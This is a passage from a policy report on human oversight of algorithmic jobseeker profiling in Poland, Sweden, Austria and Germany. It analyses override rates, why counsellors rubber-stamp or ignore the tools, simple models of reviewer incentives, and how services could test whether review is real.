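So counsellors did add something, but less than half as much as the jobseekers. The researchers derived a rule from the views of the random forest, the jobseeker and the counsellor, and the counsellor's view never changed the result. The rule predicted work within six months only if the random forest and the jobseeker both did. It was right 66.2% of the time, which probably overstates its accuracy, because the researchers had to build and test it on the same people. The revised version, *Predicting re-employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2024), also finds that counsellors' assessments add information "to a lesser extent" than jobseekers' own.

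All of this is a reason not to give counsellors a general instruction to second-guess the forecast. A service that wants better forecasts could ask jobseekers what they expect and put their answers into the model. Sweden's 11 standard questions in 2022 included whether the person expected to have a job or start studying within three months, but the answer was not among the tool's 26 inputs. Jobseekers may be too optimistic, but researchers can measure by how much. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), a randomised experiment in France, compares what jobseekers expected in October 2023 with official records of whether they were back in work three months later. If the size of the error is predictable from a person's age or work history, a service could correct for it before using the answer.

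The German counsellors made their forecasts without seeing a statistical one, so their results are weak evidence of how they would have used one. A counsellor who looks only for specific, checkable facts might do better than one who is asked for a general impression.

### Weak models and misplaced cutoffs

Swedish counsellors could not see the cutoffs, so they could do nothing about them. Rambjer tested how well different rankings identified people who would find full-time work without a programme, keeping the number left to search alone constant. Ranking by the raw score beat random selection by 2.8 percentage points. Once the agency applied its rising cutoffs, the advantage fell to 1.8 points. The cutoffs had shifted help from new jobseekers at high risk of long-term unemployment to people who were already long-term unemployed.

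That choice, which an agency might defend as policy, was management's to make and to correct. The model the agency introduced in April 2023 uses the length of unemployment as an input instead of adding it afterwards through the cutoffs. The agency puts the new model's accuracy at 74.9%, compared with 68% for the old one.

Differences between groups are harder to assign. The 2022 tool recommended a programme to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Rambjer calculates that a gap of about 7 percentage points remains after allowing for the two groups' real chances of finding work, and treats it as bias against natives. This measure is demanding because it requires recommendations to vary in proportion to a group's average chances. A low cutoff selects only the people at the very bottom, so a modest difference in averages can produce a large difference in how many people from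 each group are selected, even if every individual forecast is correct.

The counsellors narrowed the gap to 15.3% against 12.7%, mostly by sending more natives on programmes. Rambjer finds that natives' employment fell as a result. No counsellor could have known the overall percentages, or which natives the tool had wrongly passed over. Someone with the national figures would have to decide whether the gap was an error and, if so, change the model.

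### Poland: when the software departs from the law

The Polish system had faults that no interview could have revealed. The 2014 statute required job centres to offer help suited to each person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors to consider without weighting them, which left room to judge each case. The software replaced that judgement with standard answers worth between 0 and 8 points.

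Some of the questionnaire's answer options fit poorly with the law. One factor in the regulation was a person's readiness to adapt to the requirements of the labour market. The questionnaire turned this into a list of things the person might do to find a job, including working without a contract. Polish labour law requires a written contract to protect workers from such arrangements. In its handbook, the ministry nevertheless told job centres to treat every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of a good attitude. Other options, such as moving house or working abroad, went beyond what the law could demand of an unemployed person.

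The largest departure was that the ministry decided in advance how big each group should be and adjusted the formula until the pilot data came out close to 20% in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. In 2015, after the law was in force, it changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15% without telling parliament or the public. It estimated that the change would affect more than a tenth of unemployed people. The profiles therefore reflected a decision about how to divide money at least as much as they reflected people's needs. On the figures given earlier, profile I was still much smaller than the ministry intended and profile III much larger.

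In large part, the software came before the legal criteria, so programmers were not simply mistranslating the law. The ministry began work on the questionnaire in June 2012 and had a version with points by January 2013, half a year before it published a draft of the statute. It finished the questionnaire in December 2013, just before it published the draft regulation. Some of those involved saw the software as a way around rules on social rights that they considered bad but could not change.

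The statistics were weak too. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) analysed the tool using official documents and other data. They concluded that the quality of its data and the choice and use of its statistical model fell short of basic standards.

Even a Polish counsellor who questioned every profile could not have discovered the hidden points or the targets for each group. Outsiders discovered them when the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation, obtained the questionnaire and scoring rules after an administrative court held that these were public information. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) recounts how the foundation's campaign persuaded the Human Rights Commissioner, an official who defends citizens' rights, to take the law to the Constitutional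 Tribunal.

In 2018 the Tribunal ruled that the profiling provisions violated the constitution, and the government stopped using the system a year later. By then, 44% of job-centre staff had called it useless in their daily work, according to an official evaluation that GISWatch cites.

The Tribunal ruled on the narrow ground that a regulation, not a statute, specified which personal data the job centres would process. Parliament could have fixed this by moving the list into the statute, without changing the points and targets. The case ended the system but did not settle who is responsible for checking that a profiling tool does what the law says. A service could have a lawyer and an analyst together trace every question, weight and cutoff to its legal basis before launch and after each change.

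### Austria: a lower score for women

The Austrian model raised a different problem, because its treatment of groups was public. Its developers published a version of the equation in 2018. It subtracted 0.14 for being a woman and a further 0.15 for care duties, which counted only for women. It also subtracted 0.70 for being 50 or older and 0.67 for a health impairment. These numbers are on the log-odds scale, so subtracting 0.14 multiplies the odds of finding work by about 0.87. If a man had a 67% chance of finding work, a woman with an otherwise identical record would have a chance of about 64%.

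This deduction could help or harm a woman, depending on her score. The line between the high and middle groups was at 66%, so this woman would drop into the middle group, where the AMS meant to concentrate its support, and the man would not. A similar deduction would move a woman just above the boundary between the middle and low groups into the low group, where she would lose access to expensive training.

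The AMS defended the model by saying it described the labour market as it was, which could well be true. If employers pass over mothers, an accurate forecast for a mother will be lower. But a correct forecast doesn't justify giving her less help, and may be a reason to give her more. Deciding how much help mothers should get is again a choice about a and g, made for a whole group at once.

An Austrian counsellor who cancelled the deduction by hand for every woman she met would have been setting equality policy on her own, and a colleague might have set the opposite policy. The AMS's management, or the politicians above it, needed to decide whether the deduction should apply, and the litigation over data protection did not settle that question.

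### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In the legal scholarship on oversight, Green (2022) makes a much broader version of this point. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by computer, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them rely on oversight that people mostly cannot provide.

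Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction from scratch. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed them about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges do overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores supported release, and their decisions to overrule are often harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

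Green also argues that the promise of a human check makes bad tools seem respectable. He cites the AMS, which praised its model as objective and precise but called it only a second opinion when critics objected. A human check also provides someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though the detective had not made the decision to buy and use the system. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

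Green instead proposes *institutional oversight*. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the tool. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision needs individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If it plans to have people oversee the tool, it would have to show by experiment that they can, testing first with laypeople and then with its own staff. It would also keep monitoring them after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get council approval before using surveillance technology.

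The Polish case strongly supports his argument. Counsellors could change a profile, which made the system look advisory, but the important decisions were built into a formula that the ministry kept secret. The case also shows a weakness in his remedy. Poland held a public consultation and a parliamentary vote, but neither covered the points or the targets, which the ministry withheld and later changed. Approval by an elected body does little unless it covers the weights and cutoffs and lapses when anyone changes them.

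Green's claim about reviewers is also too broad for job centres. Most of his evidence concerns people who judge whether a prediction is right, and the German and Swedish figures suggest that counsellors are only moderately good at that. Asking whether somebody starts work on Monday is a different task, and Swedish counsellors did it well. Green mentions an exception in child welfare, where staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. He does not propose removing counsellors, and a service can accept his conclusion about forecasts while keeping them to check facts and hear objections.

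His demand for experiments is the part that a service could adopt tomorrow. The results may be disappointing, but it is useful to learn that before a national launch. Researchers in Switzerland gave a random subset of counsellors a statistical tool for choosing programmes. Rambjer recounts that the counsellors mostly ignored it and that employment did not differ significantly between the groups.

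### When a person and a model do better together

Green wrote before anyone had pooled the experiments on people working with AI. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone did so in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, a person and an AI system together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. But adding the AI system improved the result where people were better on their own, while adding a person tended to make it worse where the system was better.

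The systems in these experiments are now several generations old. Later studies of people at work have also had mixed results. Rambjer cites a 2025 field experiment in child protection in which staff and an algorithm achieved better outcomes together, and radiology research in which doctors and algorithms did better working separately.

The pattern in the meta-analysis favours dividing the work over having a counsellor check everything. A job-centre counsellor has an advantage when the jobseeker can tell her things that no register contains, but she has no clear advantage on the general forecast. An instruction to "review the score" therefore directs her to the part of the decision she is least likely to improve.

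## Telling real review from rubber-stamping

Once a service has decided which errors its counsellors should catch, it has to find out whether they catch them. The figure most readily available is usually the override rate. The best-known example comes from Poland, where counsellors accepted the automatic profile in 99.4% of cases. Delobelle and colleagues conclude that the system ran almost automatically, even where counsellors knew that a profile was wrong. This conclusion is probably right, but the acceptance rate alone is not enough to show it.

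### Where the 99.4% comes from

The figure comes from the labour ministry's own 2014 report on why counsellors changed profiles. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, who used the ministry's internal statistical reports, the 2014 report covers the first half-year of profiling. Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles in that period. Of the staff who did the profiling, 51.7% never changed a profile, and in 32% of job centres nobody did. A 2015 ministry letter repeats the 0.58% but gives the share of counsellors who had changed at least one profile as 49.3%, rather than the 48.3% implied by the earlier report.

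Job centres profiled 2,239,503 people between 27 May and 31 December 2014, according to the monitoring report *Sprawozdanie z monitoringu realizacji nowelizacji ustawy o promocji zatrudnienia* (Ministerstwo Pracy i Polityki Społecznej, 2015). The report lacks data from 25 offices. If counsellors changed 0.58% of those profiles, they changed about 13,000.

That half-year was unusual because job centres had to profile everybody already registered as well as the newly unemployed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think changes probably became more common later. The 99.4% comes from a rushed launch, and it would be a mistake to quote it for all five years of the system.

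The ministry read the low rate as good news. It needed to show that the tool was valid, meaning that it measured what it was supposed to. This is usually done by checking the scores against something independent, such as how long people stay unemployed. The ministry instead argued that the tool did its job because its profiles had not provoked mass opposition among job-centre staff. Yet it acknowledged in the same set of documents that staff avoided making changes, so every wrong profile that a counsellor left alone counted in the tool's favour. In November 2014 the ministry tried to encourage changes by adding a list of ready-made reasons to the software. It also used the changes that counsellors had made as one argument for moving the boundaries between profiles.

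### Why counsellors left doubtful profiles alone

Enthusiasm for the tool does not explain the acceptance rate. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) reports a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres. Staff at 44.6% of the centres said profiling did not help them direct support better, and staff at another 21.4% found it hard to say whether it was useful.

In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed one randomly chosen counsellor in each of 190 job centres about what they did when a profile looked wrong. Of these counsellors, 18% always corrected it, 40% mostly did, 9% did about half the time, 24% mostly left it as it was, and 9% never corrected it. So a third usually or always let stand a profile they thought was wrong. They did assess the case, but their assessment could not lead to a different decision, so they were still rubber-stamping. Automation bias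 is a poor description of this, since they did not believe the profile was right.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why counsellors who were critical of the algorithm so seldom contradicted it. They found that the reluctance depended on context, including ambiguous policy, electronic monitoring, local managers and working conditions. Individual counsellors also differed in how they saw their responsibility for the decision, and some worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

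*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later mixed-methods study of the same algorithm, argues that research on over-reliance has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting in which people work. It sorts the influences on oversight into four types, related to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The rest of the Polish evidence includes examples of each.

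On *policy*, the ministry allowed counsellors to change profiles but had introduced profiling to protect decisions from their subjective judgement. Overriding a profile brought that judgement back. The ministry's handbook listed a mismatch between the jobseeker's attitude and "his answers" as a reason to change a profile, which encouraged counsellors to watch for dishonest jobseekers more than for software mistakes.

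The main *organisational* constraint was time. In December 2014 the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes, according to ministry statistics reported by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. That left about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. One understaffed office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, which fills a working day. Many interviews also took place in open-plan or shared offices, where few people would want to talk about debt or drinking.

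*Professionalism* concerns what counsellors thought their job was. Some had come to see the profiles as a convenient way to divide up their time. One told the researchers it was "a big plus" that she did not have to take care of people in profile III, many of whom she believed had no interest in a job. A counsellor who thinks this way has no reason to look for people the software wrongly placed there.

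The software required a written justification for any change and displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded every change.

These four factors all applied at once and nobody varied them separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. A service that finds a very low override rate can still check for each of them before concluding that its staff are lazy or credulous.

### Judgement used before the profile appears

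Fifty-eight percent of counsellors said they mostly or always corrected profiles that looked wrong. This is harder to explain, because corrections were still not common practice in 2019. Some counsellors may have overstated how often they did this. Others may rarely have seen a profile that looked wrong, because they had already dealt with the problem while filling in the answers.

Counsellors had plenty of opportunity to influence the answers they recorded. In the 2019 survey, 82% said they reworded questions in at least half of their interviews, 62% said they changed the order of questions that often, and 61% said that something came up that often which the list of answers did not cover. Jobseekers also gave conditional answers, such as being willing to move abroad if the pay was good enough, and the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as willingness. Flaszyńska reports that Poland's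 Supreme Audit Office found similar problems in most of the job centres it inspected and warned that they could lead to the wrong profile.

The scoring rules show how much a single answer could matter. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points. People with more than 22 points in total went into profile II, and those with more than 59 went into profile III.

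Suppose that Marek, a fictional jobseeker, has 55 points from 22 of the 24 questions. The remaining two ask why he registered and whether he expects to find work on his own. He tells the counsellor that he came because he needs health insurance, that he has had no luck looking for work by himself, and that he would gladly take a job if the office had one. The counsellor could reasonably record this in several ways:

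| Reason for registering | Expects to find work | Total | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help getting work (0) | Has a chance, but needs support (0) | 55 | II |
| Health insurance (4) | Has a chance, but needs support (0) | 59 | II |
| Help getting work (0) | No chance, the office should find it (7) | 62 | III |
| Health insurance (4) | No chance, the office should find it (7) | 66 | III |

Marek gets access to the widest range of help or to almost none, depending on how the counsellor interprets one sentence. The counsellor then accepts the profile, so the case is counted in the statistics as agreement between counsellor and machine.

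The ministry kept the points secret, so counsellors could not calculate this in advance. But they could easily guess that "no chance" was the worse answer, and someone who fills in the questionnaire dozens of times a day will notice which answers tend to lead to which profile. Flaszyńska writes that after the questionnaire began to circulate on the internet, some jobseekers deliberately gave answers that would put them in profile III, so that the job centre would lose interest in them. They had good reason to, because profile III came with free health insurance and no duty to look for work.

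Similar behaviour has occurred outside job centres. *Tenure and street-level bureaucrats* (Assadi and Lundin, 2015) cites a case study in which child protection staff sometimes manipulated an assessment tool until it produced the decision they had already made.

In one sense this is a kind of oversight, because a person's judgement changes the result, and may well improve it. A counsellor who softens Marek's answer because she can see that he wants to work has probably prevented an error. But nobody can check her reasons, and Marek can't object to an answer he never sees. The counsellor may just as easily use the same freedom against someone. Some Polish counsellors made sure that homeless jobseekers ended up in profile III, whatever the scoring produced. Adjusted answers also spoil the data, because an analyst who later tests the tool will be testing it on answers that counsellors chose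 with the result in mind.

If the software keeps each version of the answers, an analyst can look for this by counting how often counsellors edited them after seeing a recommendation, and how often the edit changed the recommendation. That would miss the Polish cases, where counsellors made their judgement before the software first calculated a profile. To catch those, a second counsellor has to sit in on a sample of interviews and fill in the form independently. If the two forms often lead to different profiles, the override rate is a poor measure of how much staff influence decisions.

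### Counsellors who ignore the tool

Polish counsellors let the tool decide, but counsellors elsewhere have worked as if they had no tool. The clearest case, which Rambjer recounts, is a Swiss experiment by the economists Behncke, Frölich and Lechner in which counsellors mostly ignored the statistical recommendations.

A trial like this measures the effect of *offering* a tool, which depends on how many decisions the tool changes, so the lack of a significant effect on employment doesn't prove that the recommendations were bad. Suppose the recommendations changed one decision in twenty, and each changed decision raised a person's chance of work by a substantial 10 percentage points. Employment in the group with the tool would be only half a point higher, which is nearly impossible to tell from chance without an enormous number of jobseekers. A good tool that people ignore and a useless one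 therefore look much the same in the employment figures. Anyone who runs such a trial should report how often the recommendations changed a decision before judging whether the tool works.

Evidence from Sweden gives more detail about who ignores a tool. In 2012, eight years before it introduced the system Karin encountered, the Swedish service gave its counsellors an "assessment support tool". The tool used a questionnaire to estimate the risk of long-term unemployment and gave a result from 1 (early extra help unnecessary) to 4 (early extra help probably needed). Counsellors could disagree with the result but had to explain why in writing.

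Assadi and Lundin surveyed a random sample of 3,000 counsellors at the end of 2013. About two thirds replied, and roughly 1,500 of those used the tool in their work. Most of them, 69%, said that they ran it always or almost always when they registered somebody. Far fewer let it guide them:

| How often the counsellor's decision matched the recommendation | Share of counsellors |
|---|---|
| Always or almost always | 14% |
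| More than half of cases | 23% |
| About half | 26% |
| Less than half | 24% |
| Never or almost never | 12% |

More experienced counsellors used the tool less and followed its recommendations less often. Each additional year in the job lowered the probability that a counsellor always or almost always used the tool by about 0.5 percentage points. The probability of following the recommendation in more than half of cases fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points a year. A counsellor with 20 years' service was therefore about 8 to 10 points less likely than a newcomer to follow the tool most of the time. The average probability was 38%. The decline was steady throughout a career. It was steeper among men, whose probability of always or almost always using the tool fell by 1.1 points a year, compared with 0.4 for women. The researchers could not explain this difference.

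These questionnaire answers measure what counsellors say they do. They also compare different people at one point in time, and those who stay for 20 years may always have been more independent. When the researchers left out everybody hired after the tool arrived, the differences shrank a little, and two of the three were no longer statistically significant. Tenure is reasonable to check, but it explained only a small part of the variation between counsellors, so a service could not use it alone to predict which of them would listen to the tool.

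Interviews with 23 counsellors suggest an explanation for the pattern. One experienced counsellor said that if they thought somebody needed help, "the outcome of the tool doesn't matter". A newcomer said that without something to back up their own view that early help was needed, the answer would be no. If half of an office's counsellors give the recommendation no weight, like the first, and half give their own assessment no weight, like the second, nobody is weighing the recommendation against the facts of the case. Yet if the first group departs from the recommendation in 40% of cases and the second never does, the office's override rate is 20%, which could be mistaken for a sign of healthy independent thought.

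The comparison with Poland also weakens the popular explanation that counsellors rubber-stamp because they have to justify disagreement in writing. Both countries required this, yet over a third of the Swedish counsellors said they disagreed more often than they agreed. The paperwork may well deter people, especially when they have five minutes for an interview, but it can't by itself explain Poland's acceptance rate of 99.4%.

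### What a low override rate can prove

Two rates describe how well someone reviews recommendations. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Both rates are close to zero for a rubber-stamper. They are equal for a reviewer who overrides at random, however high they are. In real review, the hit rate is clearly higher than the false-alarm rate, which shows that the reviewer's decisions depend on whether the recommendation is right.

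The override rate mixes the two together. Write *e* for the error rate, the share of recommendations that are wrong, *o* for the override rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Every override is either a hit or a false alarm, so:

o = e × h + (1 − e) × f

The last term can't be negative, so e × h can't be larger than o. Dividing by e gives an upper limit on the hit rate:

h ≤ o / e

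The share of errors caught can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If 10% of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 0.6%, there are 1,000 errors and 60 overrides. Even if every override corrects an error, the reviewers catch 6% of the errors and miss the other 940.

This is useful because a service nearly always knows its override rate, while its reviewers' hit rate is hard to measure. It does have to assume an error rate, but it can try several. With an override rate of 0.6%, the limits are:

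| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Most errors reviewers can have caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 60% |
| 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 3% |

Nobody knows the error rate of the Polish profiles, and since the ministry never established what they measured, it is unclear what would count as an error. But counsellors' overrides could have caught most of the errors only if fewer than about 1.2% of the profiles were wrong. An error rate that low is hard to believe of a tool with untested scoring, preset group sizes and answers that counsellors collected at 20 seconds a question. By comparison, the forecasts of Sweden's later machine-learning model were wrong about a third of the time, although a wrong forecast doesn't always lead to a wrong recommendation.

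The same reasoning applies to a single counsellor, where it can be more informative. Suppose a counsellor has accepted all of her last 200 recommendations, and 5% of the tool's recommendations are wrong. If errors are independent, the probability that none of the 200 was wrong is 0.95 to the power of 200, or less than one in 20,000, so she has almost certainly approved some errors. More than half of the Polish counsellors had never changed a profile, so they had corrected none of the wrong profiles they saw.

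A service with a low override rate can claim to catch more errors than this bound allows only if it shows that its counsellors correct errors earlier, through the answers they enter. If *c* is the share of recommendations that counsellors change by editing the answers, and *e* is the share that would have been wrong without any human involvement, then the share of errors caught can't exceed (*o* + *c*) / *e*. With 0.6% overrides, 5% changed through the answers and an error rate of 10%, the limit rises from 6% to 56%. To make this claim, the service needs to have measured *c*. In Poland nobody could, because the software stored only the answer the counsellor ticked, not what the jobseeker had said.

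### Why a high override rate proves nothing

The bound can't show that a high override rate means good oversight, because it only sets a maximum on the share of errors that reviewers caught. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 20%, then o / e is 2. The maximum is then 200%, so reviewers may have caught every error or none.

Three hypothetical reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each override 200. For simplicity, there are only two possible decisions, so overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it and overriding a correct one always creates an error.

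| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overridden | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 100 | 100% | 11% | 100 |
| Bartek | 20 | 180 | 20% | 20% | 260 |
| Celina | 0 | 200 | 0% | 22% | 300 |

Bartek does no better than if he chose which recommendations to override at random. Celina does worse, since she overrides only correct ones. Surprisingly, Anna finds all 100 of the tool's errors but adds 100 of her own, so the service ends up with as many wrong decisions as if it had simply followed the tool.

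If all errors are equally bad, review improves decisions only when reviewers fix more errors than they create, so more than half of their overrides have to be right. This gets harder as the tool gets more accurate. At an error rate of 10%, there are nine correct recommendations for every wrong one, so overriding even a small share of the correct ones adds many new errors. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who catches half of the errors still adds more than she removes if she overrides more than about 1% of the correct recommendations.

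Errors often aren't equally bad. Shutting somebody out of training for two years may be much worse than giving a place to somebody who could have managed without it. If a missed error does *k* times as much damage as a false alarm, review is worthwhile when:

k × e × h > (1 − e) × f

At k = 3, Anna is well worth her salary, since she prevents 300 units of damage and causes 100. Bartek still isn't, because he prevents 60 and causes 180. Management has to choose k, for the same reason that it has to choose how to weigh need against gain. A counsellor who thinks wrongly refusing help is disastrous will override much more often than one who worries about wasting places, even if the two are equally good at spotting errors.

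All of this assumes that somebody can tell which recommendations were wrong. But as with Karin, nobody sees the outcome of the decision the counsellor didn't take, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The override rate is so popular because people can calculate it without knowing the right answer, which is also why it can't distinguish Anna from Celina.

### Matching patterns to checks

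Review differs from rubber-stamping in that the decision depends on the facts of the case. A service can test for this by giving counsellors pairs of practice files. In one pair the recommendation is the same but a fact differs, so that Karin has a job starting on Monday in one file but not in the other. Counsellors who treat both files alike are not reviewing. In another pair the facts are the same but the recommendation differs. If that never changes anyone's decision, the counsellors are ignoring the tool. Some influence is fine, since they are supposed to take the recommendation into account, but if they simply follow it in both files, they are rubber-stamping.

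People are more careful with practice files when they know they are being tested. Seeded test cases, which contain a known wrong recommendation and are mixed in with real cases, avoid this problem but take more work to set up. The table lists the patterns a service is likely to find in its own records, with the easiest check that could distinguish between the explanations for each.

| Observed pattern | Possible explanations | Check that separates them |
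|---|---|---|
| Hardly any overrides | The tool is nearly always right, or counsellors approve its errors | Seed cases with known wrong recommendations and count how many counsellors catch |
| Hardly any overrides, but many edited answers | Counsellors correct mistakes, or they steer towards a decision they have already made | Have a second counsellor fill in the form independently for a sample of interviews |
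| Many overrides | Counsellors spot errors, or they ignore the tool | Hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases and see whether decisions change |
| Override rates differ widely between counsellors | Their clients differ, or their habits do | Give all of them the same set of practice files |
| Overrides decline over the years | The tool has improved, or counsellors have stopped looking | Repeat a comparable set of seeded cases every year |
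| Counsellors say profiles are often wrong but rarely change them | They doubt their own judgement, or changing a profile costs them too much | Ask for their view in a sample of cases where disagreeing needs no justification |

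## Giving reviewers authority, time and reasons to disagree

In the 2019 survey of Polish job centres, a third of counsellors said they usually or always left a profile unchanged when they thought it was wrong. Training them to spot errors would have helped little, because they had already spotted these errors. A counsellor who corrects a profile gains something, if only the satisfaction of treating somebody properly, but she also spends time and takes a risk. A small model shows when the gain outweighs the time and risk, using illustrative numbers rather than job-centre data.

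### How sure a reviewer has to be

Let q be the chance, as the reviewer sees it, that the recommendation is wrong. G is what correcting a wrong recommendation is worth to her, c is the effort of overriding, and b is the blame she expects if the override turns out to be a mistake. Accepting costs her nothing. She overrides when:

qG > c + (1 − q)b

She spends the effort every time, but gets the blame only if the recommendation was right after all. Solving for q gives the threshold she has to pass:

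q > (c + b) / (G + b)

With G = 10, c = 3 and b = 8, the threshold is 11/18, or about 61%. A counsellor who is 55% sure that a recommendation is wrong will therefore accept it, even though she thinks it is probably wrong. If accepting also requires 3 units of effort in paperwork, the effort cancels out and the threshold falls to 8/18, or about 44%, so the same counsellor overrides the recommendation.

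If overriding a wrong recommendation takes a reviewer at least as much effort as she thinks the correction is worth, she accepts the recommendation even when she knows it is wrong. Some of the Polish counsellors may have seen overriding this way.

The service also needs to decide where the threshold should be. If it considers a missed error k times as bad as a needless override, counsellors should override when q is above 1/(1 + k). That is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 25% if a missed error is three times as bad, so a threshold of 61% is too high in both cases.

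### What it cost to disagree in Poland and Sweden

Under the Polish rules, disagreeing took more effort because reviewers had to justify changes in writing, and they had more reason to fear blame because the ministry could inspect the log of changes. The ministry later added ready-made reasons to the software, but these reduced only the effort. If they had cut c from 3 to 1 in the model, the threshold would have dropped only to 50%.

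Some counsellors had less authority in practice than the software allowed them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some local managers in the Polish case discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A deployer's duty to give reviewers authority achieves little if managers can take that authority away. The service could state in writing that counsellors need no permission to override and that managers may not hold the number of overrides against them.

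For Sweden, Rambjer's reconstructed decisions show what counsellors did in 2022 under each of the rules:

| Recommendation | Counsellor's decision | Extra requirement | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Search | Intensive Support | None | 10,953 of 118,818 (9%) |
| Independent Search | Job Search Assistance | Committee approval | 0 |
| Intensive Support | Independent Search | None | 4,034 of 5,477 (74%) |
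| Intensive Support | Job Search Assistance | Committee approval | 0 |
| Job Search Assistance | Either of the others | Written reason | 4,806 of 7,068 (68%) |

Almost 95% of decisions came before day 180 of unemployment, when the rules generally kept coaching closed, so the zeros aren't evidence that the committee stopped every move into coaching. The committee may have deterred some moves that the rules allowed, but the table can't show how many.

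Having to give a written reason did not stop counsellors from overriding recommendations. They overrode about two thirds of the recommendations for coaching, not far below the rate for Intensive Support, where they could move people to Independent Search without giving a reason. In 86% of the cases with a recorded reason, they typed their own explanation instead of taking the easier option of choosing one of eight ready-made categories.

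The model could explain why a similar requirement may have mattered more in Poland. In Sweden, the most common reason was that the jobseeker already had a job lined up. A counsellor who has heard the start date is nearly certain that coaching is unnecessary, so she meets even a high threshold, and the eligibility rules protect her from blame. A Polish counsellor who suspected that a profile was too pessimistic had much weaker grounds, and the ministry might check on her. This explanation fits the evidence, but the two countries also differed in their tools, their caseloads and the help they could offer.

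Sweden dropped the approval rule in April 2023 and has since let counsellors override in any direction. The agency introduced its new model at the same time, so a simple comparison of overrides before and after that date would mix the effects of the two changes.

### Time to find something wrong

A low threshold doesn't help a reviewer who never finds a reason for doubt. Before she looks into a case, her best estimate of q is the tool's general error rate. Suppose that this is 10% and that a closer look would tell her for certain whether the recommendation is wrong. One time in ten she would gain 10 and lose 3 to the override paperwork, so looking is worth 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 to her. If it takes more effort than that, she does better to accept the recommendation without looking. Abolishing the paperwork would raise the value of looking only to 1.

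At an error rate of 30%, checking would be worth 2.1. So the better the tool is, the less reason each reviewer has to check it. A service that wants its counsellors to check anyway has to give them time to do so, since it can't count on them to make time themselves.

Staff in Polish job centres had very little time, with interviews lasting five minutes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out that the reform gave them new duties without relieving an existing staff shortage. Similarly, AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a policy brief from a research project in eight European countries, reports that new systems often bring caseworkers additional tasks and stress. The brief gives no figures, but its finding is a reason not to plan caseloads on the assumption that a profiling tool will save time from its first day.

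How much time a review needs depends on what the reviewer has to decide. In an example from the EDPS, a person can quickly confirm that a photograph shows somebody driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. Similarly, a counsellor can ask Karin in a few seconds whether she has a job lined up, but needs a conversation to find out whether a forklift course would help her.

Protected time takes up a lot of staff capacity, and a service should work out how much before promising it. The understaffed Polish office interviewed about 65 people a day for seven minutes each. Giving one in ten of them an extra 15 minutes would take a little over an hour and a half, or as long as 14 ordinary interviews. The office would have to hire somebody or let people wait. The extra minutes would do most good where a recommendation shuts somebody out of help, where the jobseeker objects, or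 where the score is close to a cutoff.

Reviewers need to spend their time on questions whose answers could change the decision, because more time doesn't guarantee a better judgement. The German counsellors' forecasts were only modestly accurate, even after meetings of about 50 minutes.

### Targets and the employer's interests

So far G has been the same for every jobseeker, but targets can make errors about some people more worthwhile to correct than errors about others. Polish job centres with better placement results received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. One senior manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that "you have to pick raisins and invest in them", meaning spend the office's limited budget on the people most likely to succeed. Offices also improved their results by giving people in profile I help meant for profile II, which the law allowed in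 exceptional cases. Counsellors in one office saw some people in profile II once a week and some in profile III twice a year.

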